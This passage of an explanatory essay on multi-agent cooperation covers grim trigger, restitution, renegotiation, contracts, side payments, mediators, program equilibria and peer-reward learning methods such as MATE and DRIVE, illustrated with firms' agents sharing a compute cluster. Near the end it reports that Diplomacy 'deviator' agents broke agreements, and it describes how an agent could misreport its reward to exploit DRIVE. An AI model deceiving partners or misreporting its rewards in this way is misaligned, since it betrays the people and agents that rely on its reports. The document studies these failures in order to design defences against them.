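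Reported cooperation rates depend on δ as well as on the learning algorithm, partly because of this threshold. With these payoffs and a grim trigger partner, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 5.67 at δ = 0.4, but at δ = 0.6 cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting is worth 6.5.

### Getting agents to carry out the punishment

Mutual defection is a believable punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether it lasts two rounds or forever, because it is an equilibrium of the stage game.

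Tit-for-tat is less believable. Suppose both agents play it in the standard example with δ = 0.8, and B defects once. Under tit-for-tat, A defects next, while B copies A's last action and cooperates. The agents then take turns defecting, and A earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which is worth 8.33. If A cooperated instead, both would go back to cooperating and A would earn 10. A therefore does better by not retaliating, so both agents playing tit-for-tat is not a subgame perfect equilibrium at this δ.

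Returning to a stage equilibrium is sometimes no punishment. In Aumann's example, Rowena proposes a division and Colin can cancel it. The stage equilibrium is the greedy division, which gives her 100 instead of 10. Colin can deter her only by cancelling, but he gives up 1 each round he does, so his threat to cancel for ever is not credible.

Colin can fix this by making the threat shorter and adding a promise. Let δ = 0.99. After a greedy division, Colin cancels the next ten divisions, and then both return to the even division. Rowena stays greedy during those ten rounds, which makes no difference to her because she gets nothing either way. If Colin accepts a division too early, the ten rounds start again.

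- Rowena gains 90 by being greedy once. The ten cancelled rounds cost her 10 each, worth about 95 after discounting, so she divides evenly. (Nine rounds would cost her only 86.)
- Colin, with all ten rounds ahead of him, earns nothing for ten rounds and 10 a round after that, which is worth 904 now. If he accepts 1 and restarts the count, he gets 1 + 0.99 × 904 = 896. He therefore cancels.

The threat is credible only because Colin is promised a reward for carrying it out. If he gives up 1 a round now, the even division returns, and in it he earns 10.

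Fudenberg and Maskin use the same idea to prove the folk theorem for two agents. After any defection, both agents hold each other down to their security values for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the agreed outcome. If either agent stops punishing early, the punishment restarts. It must last long enough to cancel the largest gain from cheating, but be short enough that an agent starting the punishment still expects to average more than its security value, counting the cooperation that follows.

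This can sustain cooperation between agents too impatient for grim trigger. Suppose each firm in the standard example can also shut the cluster down for a week. A firm that does so gets −1, and a firm whose partner does so gets 0 unless it orders a shutdown too. At δ = 0.4, even permanent mutual defection lowers a cheating firm's discounted payoff by only 0.67, which is less than the gain of 1 from cheating. If both firms instead respond to any defection by shutting the cluster down for one week and then cooperating again, each gets −1 instead of 2 that week. That loss of 3 is worth 1.2 after discounting, which is more than the gain from cheating.

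Both agents would also take part in the shutdown, because an agent that refuses saves 1 this week but again loses 1.2 by facing another shutdown next week instead of cooperation. The scheme works for any δ of at least 1/3. A two-week shutdown would be a larger threat, but self-interested agents wouldn't carry it out at δ = 0.4. Its value, including the cooperation afterwards, is −0.87, and an agent can guarantee itself 0 by never taking part.

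Restarting the punishment avoids a problem with an older method, in which the agents punish the cheat, then punish anyone who failed to punish the cheat, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which a punishing agent gets −2 a round and the agent it punishes gets 0. An agent will accept the −2 only if the punishment for refusing is longer than the original one, and the punishment for refusing to impose that must be longer still. Discounting makes distant rounds nearly worthless, so lengthening a punishment adds less and less to its force. Each further level needs a discount factor δ still closer to 1, and no δ below 1 is high enough for all of them.

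With three or more agents, there may be no combination of actions that punishes all of them at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore have the other agents punish the cheat for a fixed time, after which each punisher is rewarded with slightly more per round than it would have received if it had been the cheat. An agent that refuses to punish is punished next and loses this reward.

A small bonus is enough to make patient agents punish. Suppose punishing lowers an agent's payoff by 3 a round for five rounds, and the bonus then raises it by 0.2 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the total discounted loss is 14.7 and the gain is 19.0, so the agent would punish for the bonus alone. At δ = 0.9, the loss is 12.3 and the gain is only 1.2.

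### One punishment for every offence

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that any outcome agents can sustain in a subgame perfect equilibrium without randomising, they can also sustain with a *simple penal code*. This code sets one planned course of play for each agent, which begins whenever that agent deviates. The planned course is the equilibrium that is worst for that agent. It is the same whether the agent deviated from the original agreement, another agent's punishment or its own, and however much it gained.

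For two agents, the designer therefore needs to specify only three courses of play: the agreed one, A's punishment and B's punishment. The designer then checks that neither agent gains at any step by deviating once and triggering its own punishment. The shutdown scheme is a simple penal code in which both punishments are the same, and the two calculations above are the only checks it needs.

Requiring threats to be believable need not rule out any payoffs. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990) gives conditions under which subgame perfect equilibria support exactly the same payoffs as Nash equilibria when the discount factor δ is above a threshold that the designer can compute.

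The harshest punishment sometimes requires the punisher to randomise, as an attack policy in FolkEgal might. The other agents see which action the punisher took but not the probabilities behind it, so they can't tell whether it randomised correctly. Fudenberg and Maskin adjust the punisher's later rewards so that it has no reason to prefer any of the actions it randomises between. But the right adjustment depends on δ, and a designer will rarely know another owner's δ exactly. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria that don't depend on the exact δ. It finds that this requirement makes randomised actions hard to enforce and rules out some payoffs that the folk theorem allows. It also finds that the restriction becomes relatively more severe as agents observe each other less well. A punishment with fixed actions is therefore safer when one is harsh enough.

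### When both sides would rather forgive

In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no agent gains by abandoning a punishment alone, but the agents might agree to abandon it together. Suppose A defects against B, which plays grim trigger, and δ = 0.8. Each agent now expects 5 from permanent mutual defection, but could get 10 if both cooperated again. If they can talk, A may suggest that they resume cooperating, and B would gain 5 by agreeing. But if A expects B to agree, the threat no longer deters A. A punishment of two rounds of mutual defection has the same weakness, and so does the shutdown.

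Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that it is inconsistent to believe both that cooperation is possible and that one defection would end it for ever. They call a subgame perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of the situations it can lead to is worse for both agents than another. Grim trigger fails this test because both agents prefer the situation before a defection to the one after it. Unconditional defection passes because it leads to only one situation, so the test shows whether agents would stick to a plan, not whether the plan is good.

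To pass the test and still deter, a punishment must hurt the cheat without hurting its partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Farrell and Maskin have the cheat cooperate while its partner defects, after which both go back to cooperating. If the cheat refuses, its punishment starts again. At δ = 0.8 in the standard example, one round of this *restitution* is enough:

- If A cheats, it gets 3, then 0, and then 2 a round, worth 9.4 in total. Cooperating throughout is worth 10.
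- Once A has cheated, making restitution is worth 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. If A defects instead, it gets 1 and still owes the restitution, for a total of 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4.
- B expects 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 from the restitution, and 10 if it forgives A at once. B therefore has no reason to forgive.

This works for any δ of at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger. The agents also could not find another arrangement that both preferred, because any average of the four outcomes that gives the cheat more than 0 gives its partner less than 3. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, also observed that cooperation in this game can survive renegotiation, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, generalised the result.

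For other two-agent games, Farrell and Maskin look for a pair of actions to punish each agent. The culprit must get less than under the agreement, even if it makes its best reply, and its partner must get at least as much as under the agreement. If such a pair exists for each agent, patient agents can sustain the agreement. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found an error in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019). The restitution example doesn't depend on that proof, since the three calculations above check it directly.

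In some games, the possibility of renegotiation rules out very unequal agreements. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that share a market and could together earn a monopoly's profit. Each firm must receive more than one ninth of that profit if they compete by choosing how much to produce, and almost a third (about 0.318) if they compete by setting prices. Without renegotiation, threats between patient firms could sustain any division that gave both something.

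The condition can also rule out cooperation entirely. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, or both get 0 if they tie. Two agents that agreed to take turns winning would average 1/2 each, compared with 1/3 if they played at random. But whatever the punisher plays, the culprit's best reply earns at least as much as the punisher gets. No punishment can therefore satisfy the punisher and still hurt the culprit, so only random play meets the condition. But *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that in almost all two-agent games, patient agents have an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof.

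Economists still disagree about how to model renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin themselves consider the weak test too lenient, because the agents might switch to a different equilibrium that both prefer. They propose a stronger test that rules this out, but some games have no equilibrium that passes it. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models the agents' proposals to renegotiate, and under its definition, outcomes that survive renegotiation always exist.

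Restitution is the natural choice for a designer if the agents can talk to each other and agree on who defected. The designer could instead build agents that ignore any proposal to cancel a punishment. This makes a harsh threat believable if the other side can verify that the agents are built this way, but they would also punish a mistake that everybody wanted to forgive.

### A known last round

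Punishment requires future rounds. If the agents know which round is the last, the right-hand side of the deterrence condition is zero in that round, and therefore in every earlier round, so cooperation unravels from the last round back to the first.

This argument depends on the last round having only one equilibrium. Suppose that after their last week on the cluster the two firms must exchange data, and each chooses a file format. They get 2 each if both choose the new format, 0.5 each if both choose the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. Matching on either format is an equilibrium, so the agents can agree to use the new format if nobody has overbooked and the old one otherwise. Overbooking in the last week then gains 1 but loses 1.5 a step later, so it isn't worthwhile if δ is at least 2/3. Fudenberg and Maskin credit Benoit and Krishna, and Friedman, with showing that repeating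 a game with several equilibria a fixed number of times can produce results like the folk theorem's. The weakness in this example is that both firms would still prefer the new format after a defection, so they could renegotiate to avoid the punishment.

Doubt about the partner also helps. Fudenberg and Maskin's result for games with a known end makes it possible to estimate how long cooperation lasts. Suppose each agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its partner will play grim trigger regardless of payoff, and that neither agent discounts the future. With *k* rounds left, an agent that defects gets at most 3 now and 1 in each later round, or *k* + 2 in total. An agent that cooperates until its partner defects gets 2*k* if the partner is of the stubborn kind, and at least *k* − 1 if it isn't. Cooperating is better if

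0.01 × 2*k* + 0.99 × (*k* − 1) > *k* + 2,

which holds whenever at least 300 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the agents can therefore sustain cooperation for at least the first 700. If the chance is 5 per cent, they need only 60 remaining rounds. The calculation assumes the worst about an ordinary partner, so cooperation may last longer than this.

The simplest remedy is to keep the agents from knowing which round is last. If the interaction stops after each round with probability 0.2, then δ is 0.8 and there is no known last round to reason back from. But this fails if the agents know of a fixed limit, such as a budget that will run out after 50 rounds. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* argues that a random end is not a satisfactory solution because the folk theorem then allows a great many outcomes. This is a serious problem for economists predicting what firms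 will do, but it matters less to designers who have already agreed on the outcome they want.

### Punishing by mistake

So far, each agent has seen exactly what the other did. When agents make mistakes, a long punishment becomes expensive even if nobody ever cheats. Suppose that in 5 per cent of cooperative rounds one agent misreads the other's cooperation as defection, and both then carry out the punishment. Suppose also that the agents notice every real defection, and that no errors occur during a punishment. Let *V* be the value of being in a cooperative round and *W* the value of being at the start of a punishment. Then

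*V* = 2 + δ(0.95*V* + 0.05*W*).

With δ = 0.99, grim trigger gives *W* = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so *V* = 6.95/0.0595, or about 117. If the agents instead defect for two rounds and then return to cooperation, *W* = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99²*V*, which gives *V* of about 191. Cooperation without errors would be worth 200, and permanent defection is worth 100. Under either punishment, the agents cooperate for 20 rounds on average before a mistake. Grim trigger then ends cooperation permanently, which loses most of its benefit, while the shorter punishment interrupts it for only two rounds.

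The designer still has to check that two rounds deter. An honest agent already faces a 5 per cent chance of punishment, so cheating raises the chance by 95 percentage points instead of 100. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.99 × (*V* − *W*). With two rounds, *V* − *W* is 1.81, so the loss is 1.70 and outweighs the gain of 1. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Length of punishment | Value of cooperating | Expected loss from cheating | Does it deter? |
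|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 195 | 0.90 | No |
| 2 rounds | 191 | 1.70 | Yes |
| 3 rounds | 187 | 2.44 | Yes |
| 10 rounds | 168 | 6.10 | Yes |
| For ever | 117 | 15.81 | Yes |

The designer should choose the shortest punishment that deters cheating, which is two rounds here. If the agents noticed only 60 per cent of real defections, cheating would raise the chance of punishment by 55 percentage points. Two rounds would then reduce a cheat's expected payoff by 0.99, which is slightly too little to deter cheating, so the designer would need three. The length of punishment needed therefore depends on the error rates as well as the payoffs, and the error rates are hard to measure when actions aren't labelled as cooperation or defection.

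Tit-for-tat does badly under these errors despite its short punishment. After one misreading, the agents take turns defecting. A second misreading makes both defect permanently, because neither ever mistakes a real defection for cooperation.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that demand has fallen. In the model, whenever the price drops below a set level, the firms produce competitively for a fixed time and then return to the restricted output. This threat keeps every firm from cheating, so these competitive periods occur only after demand falls.

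The firms can work out that nobody cheated, but they must carry out the punishment anyway. If they excused low prices that were probably due to weak demand, a firm could overproduce and blame demand. The temptation to renegotiate is also strongest at this point, since both sides would gain by calling off the punishment and neither believes the other cheated.

Finding the best balance between deterrence and mistaken punishment is harder in general, because the agents can use many signals and responses. Garrido-Merchán describes Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's method for signals that all the agents see. The method looks for a set of payoffs in which the agents can achieve each payoff by choosing actions now and promising, for each signal, a later payoff from the same set. The largest such set contains every payoff that the agents can sustain.

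Mistakes lose less payoff under restitution because it mostly moves payoff from one agent to the other instead of destroying it. A round of restitution gives the agents 3 in total, compared with 4 for cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If the errors in the example fall equally on both agents and each leads to one round of restitution, cooperating is worth about 198, and agents still gain nothing by cheating. This assumes the agents agree on who owes whom. An agent that receives restitution earns 3 instead of 2, so if only that agent can see what happened, it gains by claiming that an honest partner cheated. Mutual defection loses more of the total payoff, but it gives neither agent a reason to make a false accusation.

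## Promising rewards through payments, contracts and mediators

No threat can produce some kinds of cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues give a small example, adapted here to the cluster. B has a job worth 10 that can run only if A gives up its slot for the week. The slot is worth 1 to A.

| | B submits the job | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives up its slot** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps its slot** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

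The total would rise from 1 to 10 if A gave up the slot. But A can guarantee itself 1 by keeping it, and can never get more. No equilibrium can give A less than this security value, so A keeps the slot in every round, however patient the agents are and whatever B threatens.

If B commits to pay A 5 for the slot, both end up with 5. Any payment between 1 and 10 would make both better off. Such a *side payment* only moves payoff from B to A, but it lets A get 5 in a game that otherwise never gives A more than 1. The payment must be in something both agents value about equally, such as money or cluster time. Tewolde and colleagues point out that many goods lose much of their value when they change hands.

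When the agents meet every week, A can make B's promise believable without a court by threatening to keep its slot for ever once B fails to pay. Suppose B promises to pay *p* after each week in which A gives way. If B withholds one payment, it gains *p* but loses 10 − *p* in every later week. By the deterrence condition from the last section, B will pay if δ is at least *p*/10. A larger payment therefore requires a more patient B. For example, B will pay 2 a week if δ is at least 0.2, but 9 a week only if δ is at least 0.9.

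### A contract that costs nothing to keep

In a single round there is no later week, so the agents need a *contract*, a rule for payments that someone will enforce after they have acted. For the standard example, let an agent that defects on a cooperating partner pay that partner *t*:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **A defects** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

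If *t* is greater than 1, cooperating is better for A whatever B does. A earns 2 instead of 3 − *t* when B cooperates, and *t* instead of 1 when B defects. The same holds for B, so both cooperate and neither pays. The agents don't need memory or patience. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses a contract of this kind with a transfer of 1.5.

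In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) reverse the contract, so that each agent pays the other for cooperating instead of paying a fine for defecting. As long as both agents sign, this produces the same payoff table as fining defection, because the two payments cancel when both cooperate, and only the defector pays when just one cooperates.

Both agents have to sign. If only B were bound, with *t* = 1.5, A would want to defect whenever B cooperated. In the only equilibrium, both would choose at random, with A cooperating two times in three and B one time in three. Their average payoffs would be 1.67 for A and 1.33 for B.

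The enforcer also has to be able to collect the payment. An agent that has already defected has no reason to pay, so each firm might deposit *t* with the cluster's operator before the week begins. The operator must also be able to tell who overbooked. Suppose it reports 60 per cent of defections, wrongly reports 5 per cent of cooperative actions, and makes each reported agent pay its partner *t*. Defecting gains 1 but raises the chance of paying by 55 percentage points, so *t* has to be more than about 1.82 to deter it. If both agents cooperate, neither loses money on average from false reports, because each receives as much as it pays.

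### Promises that agents make alone

The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that problems can arise when agents each bind themselves separately instead of signing a joint contract. In their model, all the agents simultaneously announce binding payments of any size, without needing anyone's consent, and then play the game. Tewolde and colleagues cite the result as showing that such promises don't achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

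The other Prisoner's Dilemma from the last section shows why. In that game, an agent gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being the only cooperator. Suppose each agent has promised to pay its partner 2.5 if it alone defects. An agent that defects alone then keeps only 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, so both cooperate.

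If A now reduces its own promise to 1.2, B is still bound by its promise of 2.5, so it still cooperates if A does. If A defects, B gets 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates then too. A can therefore count on B's cooperation while it defects, pays B 1.2 and keeps 3.8. A has no reason to promise the 2.5 that would keep A itself from defecting, because 1.2 is enough to make B cooperate. B can make the same calculation. If both reduce their promises to 1.2, each wants to be the only defector, which makes the game Chicken.

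This failure depends on the payoffs. In the standard example, A would have to pay B more than 1 to cooperate while A defects, which would leave A with less than the 2 it gets by cooperating, so mutual promises hold. They break down when an agent gains more by defecting on a cooperator than it loses by cooperating with a defector. In the game above the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, while in the standard example both are 1.

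An agent can also use a promised payment as a threat. Geffner and colleagues give a lopsided game of Chicken in which each player gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only A swerves, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If only B swerves, A gets 2 and B gets 0. The total is highest, at 3, when only A swerves. But A can promise to pay B 20 if that happens. Swerving while B goes straight would then leave A with −19, which is worse than the −10 from a crash, so A does best by going straight whatever B does. B then does best by swerving, so A gets 2, B gets 0, and A never pays the 20.

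### Contracts that need consent

One safeguard is to require the other side's agreement before anything takes effect. In Christoffersen and colleagues' version, one agent proposes a contract before play begins, and the others accept or reject it. If everyone accepts, the contract's payments are binding. Otherwise, the agents play the original game. In a Markov game, the payments can depend on the state as well as on the agents' actions.

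*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version, proves that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium has the largest possible total payoff. This result is much stronger than the folk theorem, which allows both good and bad equilibria.

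Suppose two agents are heading for an outcome that wastes some payoff. The proposer could offer a contract that makes the best joint plan each agent's best choice, gives the partner slightly more than it would get without a contract, and leaves the rest for the proposer. The partner would accept, so the wasteful outcome is not an equilibrium. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, by contrast, defection by everyone remains an equilibrium. The agents can all reject the contract, since an agent that expects the other to reject it gains nothing by accepting.

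The same argument implies that the proposer gets the whole gain from cooperation. In the standard example, A could propose that a lone defector pays its partner 2.5, and that B pays A 1 if both cooperate. Cooperating is then the best choice for each agent whatever the other does, and the payoffs are 3 for A and 1 for B. The result is efficient, but B gets only what it would have got with no contract, and it would refuse anything less. Designers who want an egalitarian outcome would have to restrict which contracts agents can propose, or at least choose the proposer at random, which gives each agent 2 on average.

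Another option is to let either side offer payments. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) studies players who take turns making these offers and can opt out of the negotiation. In equilibrium, each player gets at least the payoff it expected from the original game.

The range of contracts available also matters. If the largest payment on offer in the standard example were 0.8, no contract would deter anyone. Haupt and colleagues prove that richer sets of contracts lead to higher total payoffs even when agents see only part of the state, so a designer can add options without spoiling the incentives. But more contracts give learning agents more to explore. An agent can't tell how useful a contract is until it has learned how to act under it, and it gets little practice with contracts that nobody signs. Haupt and colleagues address this with a training method adapted from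 multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns to serve many different goals.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. The games ranged from single-move dilemmas to simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Contracts raised the total payoff, which shows that selfish learners can discover and use good contracts. But the simulator collected every payment automatically, so the experiments do not show how well contracts work when an agent can dispute what happened or refuse to pay.

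### Building a contract in small steps

Geffner and colleagues look for a safeguard that doesn't give anybody a veto over another agent's promises. Suppose A and B each choose whether to stay with an old system or switch to a new one:

| | B stays | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **A switches** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The total payoff is highest, at 7, if both agents switch, but B would be worse off. A could share the gain, but if it can make one binding promise of any size, it will offer as little as possible. Once A switches, B gets −2 if it doesn't switch, so a payment of 1 is enough to make it switch too. B ends up with −2, compared with 0 before A's promise.

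In the staged protocol, an agent can promise only a small amount in each step, here at most 1. After every step the agents vote, and they go on only if both agree. Promises already made remain binding. The agents can then reach payoffs of 4 and 3 as follows:

1. A promises B 1 if both switch, and repeats this in each of six steps, which turns 10 and −3 into 4 and 3.
2. If A leaves out a step, promises something else or stops early, the promising phase ends and both stay with the old system.
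3. After the sixth step they end the phase and both switch.

A would like to stop after one step, when switching together is already an equilibrium and would give it 9. But if A stops, B expects A to stay and stays too, so A gets 0. This response is believable because each step allows a promise of at most 1. An agent that switches alone loses 2, which no single promise can make up for, so staying together remains an equilibrium after any deviation.

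Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in any game with finitely many actions and a Nash equilibrium that small changes in the payoffs can't destroy. If a division of the largest possible total payoff gives each agent more than that equilibrium does, a small enough limit on the steps lets the agents reach that division in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

The condition on the starting equilibrium matters. Geffner and colleagues describe a game in which both agents get 5 in equilibrium but could each get 6 in another outcome. In that equilibrium, each agent has a second action that would give it just as much. By promising as little as 0.01, A can make its own second action always the better one, and then end the phase immediately. B's best reply then gives A 9 and B only 2.

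Agents don't need to pay each other if they can promise to *burn*, or destroy, some of their own payoff. In the standard example, each agent could promise, in three steps of 0.4, to burn a total of 1.2 if it alone defects. Defecting on a cooperator would then be worth 1.8, less than the 2 from cooperating, and if both cooperate, nobody burns anything. Agents can use such promises to reach any outcome that is better for both than the starting equilibrium. Burning wouldn't help with the switch to the new system, because somebody has to compensate B.

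This shows that good equilibria exist, but not that agents will find them. Geffner and colleagues suggest that the agents agree beforehand on a default division, such as equal shares of the gain, to avoid arguing over which equilibrium to aim for. The number of steps could also be a problem in practice, because it grows as the limit shrinks, and the proof gives no convenient formula for how small the limit has to be.

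### Mediators and programs that read each other

An agent can also make a conditional promise about its actions instead of payments, such as "I will cooperate if you do." If both agents move at the same time, neither can keep this promise on its own, because it doesn't yet know what the other will do. A *mediator*, which Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2009, can keep it for them. The mediator announces in advance what it will do in each case, and each agent then chooses whether to delegate its decision to the mediator or act for itself. To keep this promise, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone.

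| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse for A than acting for itself, whatever B does, and it is better than defecting when B delegates. The mediator has no power over an agent that doesn't delegate. It moves no money and needs no record of past play, but both agents must trust it to act as announced. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium here too.

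In 2004, Tennenholtz proposed a version without a third party. Each owner submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. If both owners submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", both programs cooperate. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the owner who deviated gets a payoff of at most 1. Geffner and colleagues treat such a *program equilibrium* as another form of mediation, with the machine that runs the programs as the mediator.

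Comparing text is fragile because two programs that do the same thing but differ in a variable name will defect on each other, and separate designers are unlikely to write identical code. A program could instead simulate its partner to see what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how its partner plays against it and copies that move. Two copies always cooperate, since every chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright. If ε is 0.05, a program that always defects gets 3 one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.1, so its owner would do better with one that cooperates.

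Programs and mediators can sustain in a single round much of the cooperation that trigger strategies sustain in a repeated game. But they only choose among the game's own outcomes, so only a payment can persuade A to give up its slot in the opening example. Tewolde and colleagues found that, with language-model agents, contracts were somewhat more effective than mediators, and both were more effective than repetition.

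### Rewards that learning agents send each other

Reinforcement-learning agents improve by trial and error, repeating actions that earned a high numerical reward. Researchers have tried letting agents add to each other's rewards during training without a contract. In *gifting*, an agent has an extra action that sends reward to another agent. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that gifting can't change a game's Nash equilibria. A gift lowers the giver's own reward, and in a single round the receiver has already acted, so a selfish agent gives nothing. Gifts can only help by changing what the agents learn during training.

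In Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), each agent learns a function that takes in what all the others did and returns a reward to give each of them. This assumes that the agent can see everyone's actions. In *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues object that gifting and LIO work in only one direction. The receiver can't respond and no agent can impose a penalty, so an agent that has learned to cooperate has no defence against one that takes the rewards and exploits it.

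In Phan and colleagues' own method, MATE, agents also reply to the rewards they receive. After each step, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours a token of fixed value as thanks. Each neighbour sends back a reward of the same size if it is also doing at least as well as it expected, counting the token, and a penalty of that size if it isn't. Two cooperators each gain two tokens, while an exploiter loses one and its victim gains one. In three social dilemmas, MATE reached and maintained significantly more cooperation than earlier methods of this kind.

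The size of the token is the weak point. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, calculate how large it must be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It must be at least the larger of two amounts: what an agent loses by cooperating with a defector, and a third of what it gains by defecting on a cooperator. In the standard example these are 1 and 1/3, so a token of 1 is just enough. If the firms counted in units a tenth the size, every payoff would be ten times as large and the token would have to be 10. Altmann and colleagues also found that LIO cooperated well under one set of payoffs but much less once they rescaled them, although the dilemma was the same.

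Their alternative, DRIVE, has no fixed token. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what reward it received. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference, which both then use to adjust their rewards. If A keeps defecting while B cooperates, A reports a reward of 3, B's average is 0, and B sends back −3. A's reward then falls to 0 and B's rises to 3.

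| | Payoffs in the game | Rewards with MATE, token of 1.5 | Rewards with DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

DRIVE effectively swaps the payoffs of exploiter and victim, so cooperating earns the higher reward whatever the partner does, in any Prisoner's Dilemma and at any scale. Altmann and colleagues note that this changes the incentives but doesn't guarantee that learning agents will settle on cooperation.

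The more serious problem is that these rewards are only numbers in a training program. With MATE, two cooperators are credited with 5 each, while their owners still get 2 each. Suppose A's owner uses either method faithfully, while B's owner lets B send the expected messages but trains it on its real payoffs, so B learns to defect. A's adjusted reward for cooperating with B is 1.5 under MATE or 3 under DRIVE, compared with 1 for defecting, so A learns to keep cooperating. A's rewards look good during training, but its owner gets 0 a week. A defector that follows the rest of DRIVE's protocol can also easily get around it by reporting a lower reward than it received.

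Peer rewards are therefore useful when one developer trains all the agents, or can check how the others were trained. Rival owners would need a contract, under which the rewards are real transfers that somebody enforces.

### Agreements that nothing enforces

Agents can also make agreements without an enforcer and punish those who break them. Kramár and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, using a game where seven players compete for territory, form alliances and move at the same time. Their agents offered each other contracts that limited each side's moves in the next turn. When the contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate did better than agents that couldn't.

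Kramár and colleagues then removed the enforcement and added *deviators*, agents that negotiated like the rest but broke a contract when another move looked better. Deviators easily exploited groups of honest negotiators. One defence was to stop making contracts with an agent that had broken one. A harsher one, sanctioning, was to choose moves that would lower that agent's payoff. Sanctioning greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, and agreements between the agents became mostly truthful.

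The deterrence condition explains why sanctioning is a stronger defence than refusing further contracts. Refusal takes away only what the deviator would have gained from those contracts, which may be less than it gains from a well-timed betrayal. Sanctioning adds a further loss, but the agents that impose it have to give up moves they could have used for themselves.

### What promises and threats cost

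A promised reward costs more as more agents comply, whereas a threat has to be carried out only against those that don't. Suppose an agent wants ten others to cooperate with it, and cooperating costs each of them 1. Paying 1.1 to each that cooperates costs 11 a round if all do and nothing if none does. If the agent instead threatens to punish defectors, and each punishment costs it 1, it spends nothing if all cooperate and 10 if none does. The threat is cheaper if more than about 48 per cent cooperate. Threats therefore suit rules that almost all agents keep, such as a quota, while payments suit occasional favours, such as giving up a slot.

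Some promises are also free. In other work that Geffner and colleagues describe, Monderer and Tennenholtz have an outsider promise payments only for outcomes that won't occur. The two firms choosing a file format in the last section could get stuck on the old one, which pays 0.5 each, because switching alone pays nothing. Suppose the cluster's operator promises 1 to a firm that chooses the new format when the other doesn't. Each firm then does best by choosing the new format whatever the other does, so both choose it and the operator pays nothing. This works because both choosing the new format was already an equilibrium, and the firms needed only reassurance. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an outsider would have to pay both agents more than 1 every time they cooperated.

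When the payer can't see what the other side is giving up, the other side can exaggerate its value to get a larger payment. A would give up its slot for anything over 1, but it gains by claiming that the slot is worth 6. Worse, if A's firm pays B to stop overbooking, B has a reason to start. A contract avoids the second problem if both sides sign it before anyone has misbehaved and it requires the defector to pay, because overbooking then never earns anyone a payment.

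Threats have a different hidden drawback, which is that they can drive agents away. An agent that accepts a payment is better off than if it had never met the payer, so it has a reason to take part. An agent under threat may be worse off for having joined, and it will then move its jobs to another cluster if it can.

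## Recognising defection when actions carry no labels

Threats and payments only work if somebody can tell whether an agent kept to the agreement. The tables so far made this easy by naming one of the actions "defect", but real actions have no such labels. If A's agent books forty extra machines at three in the morning, B may be unaffected, but two extra machines at noon may delay B's most urgent job.

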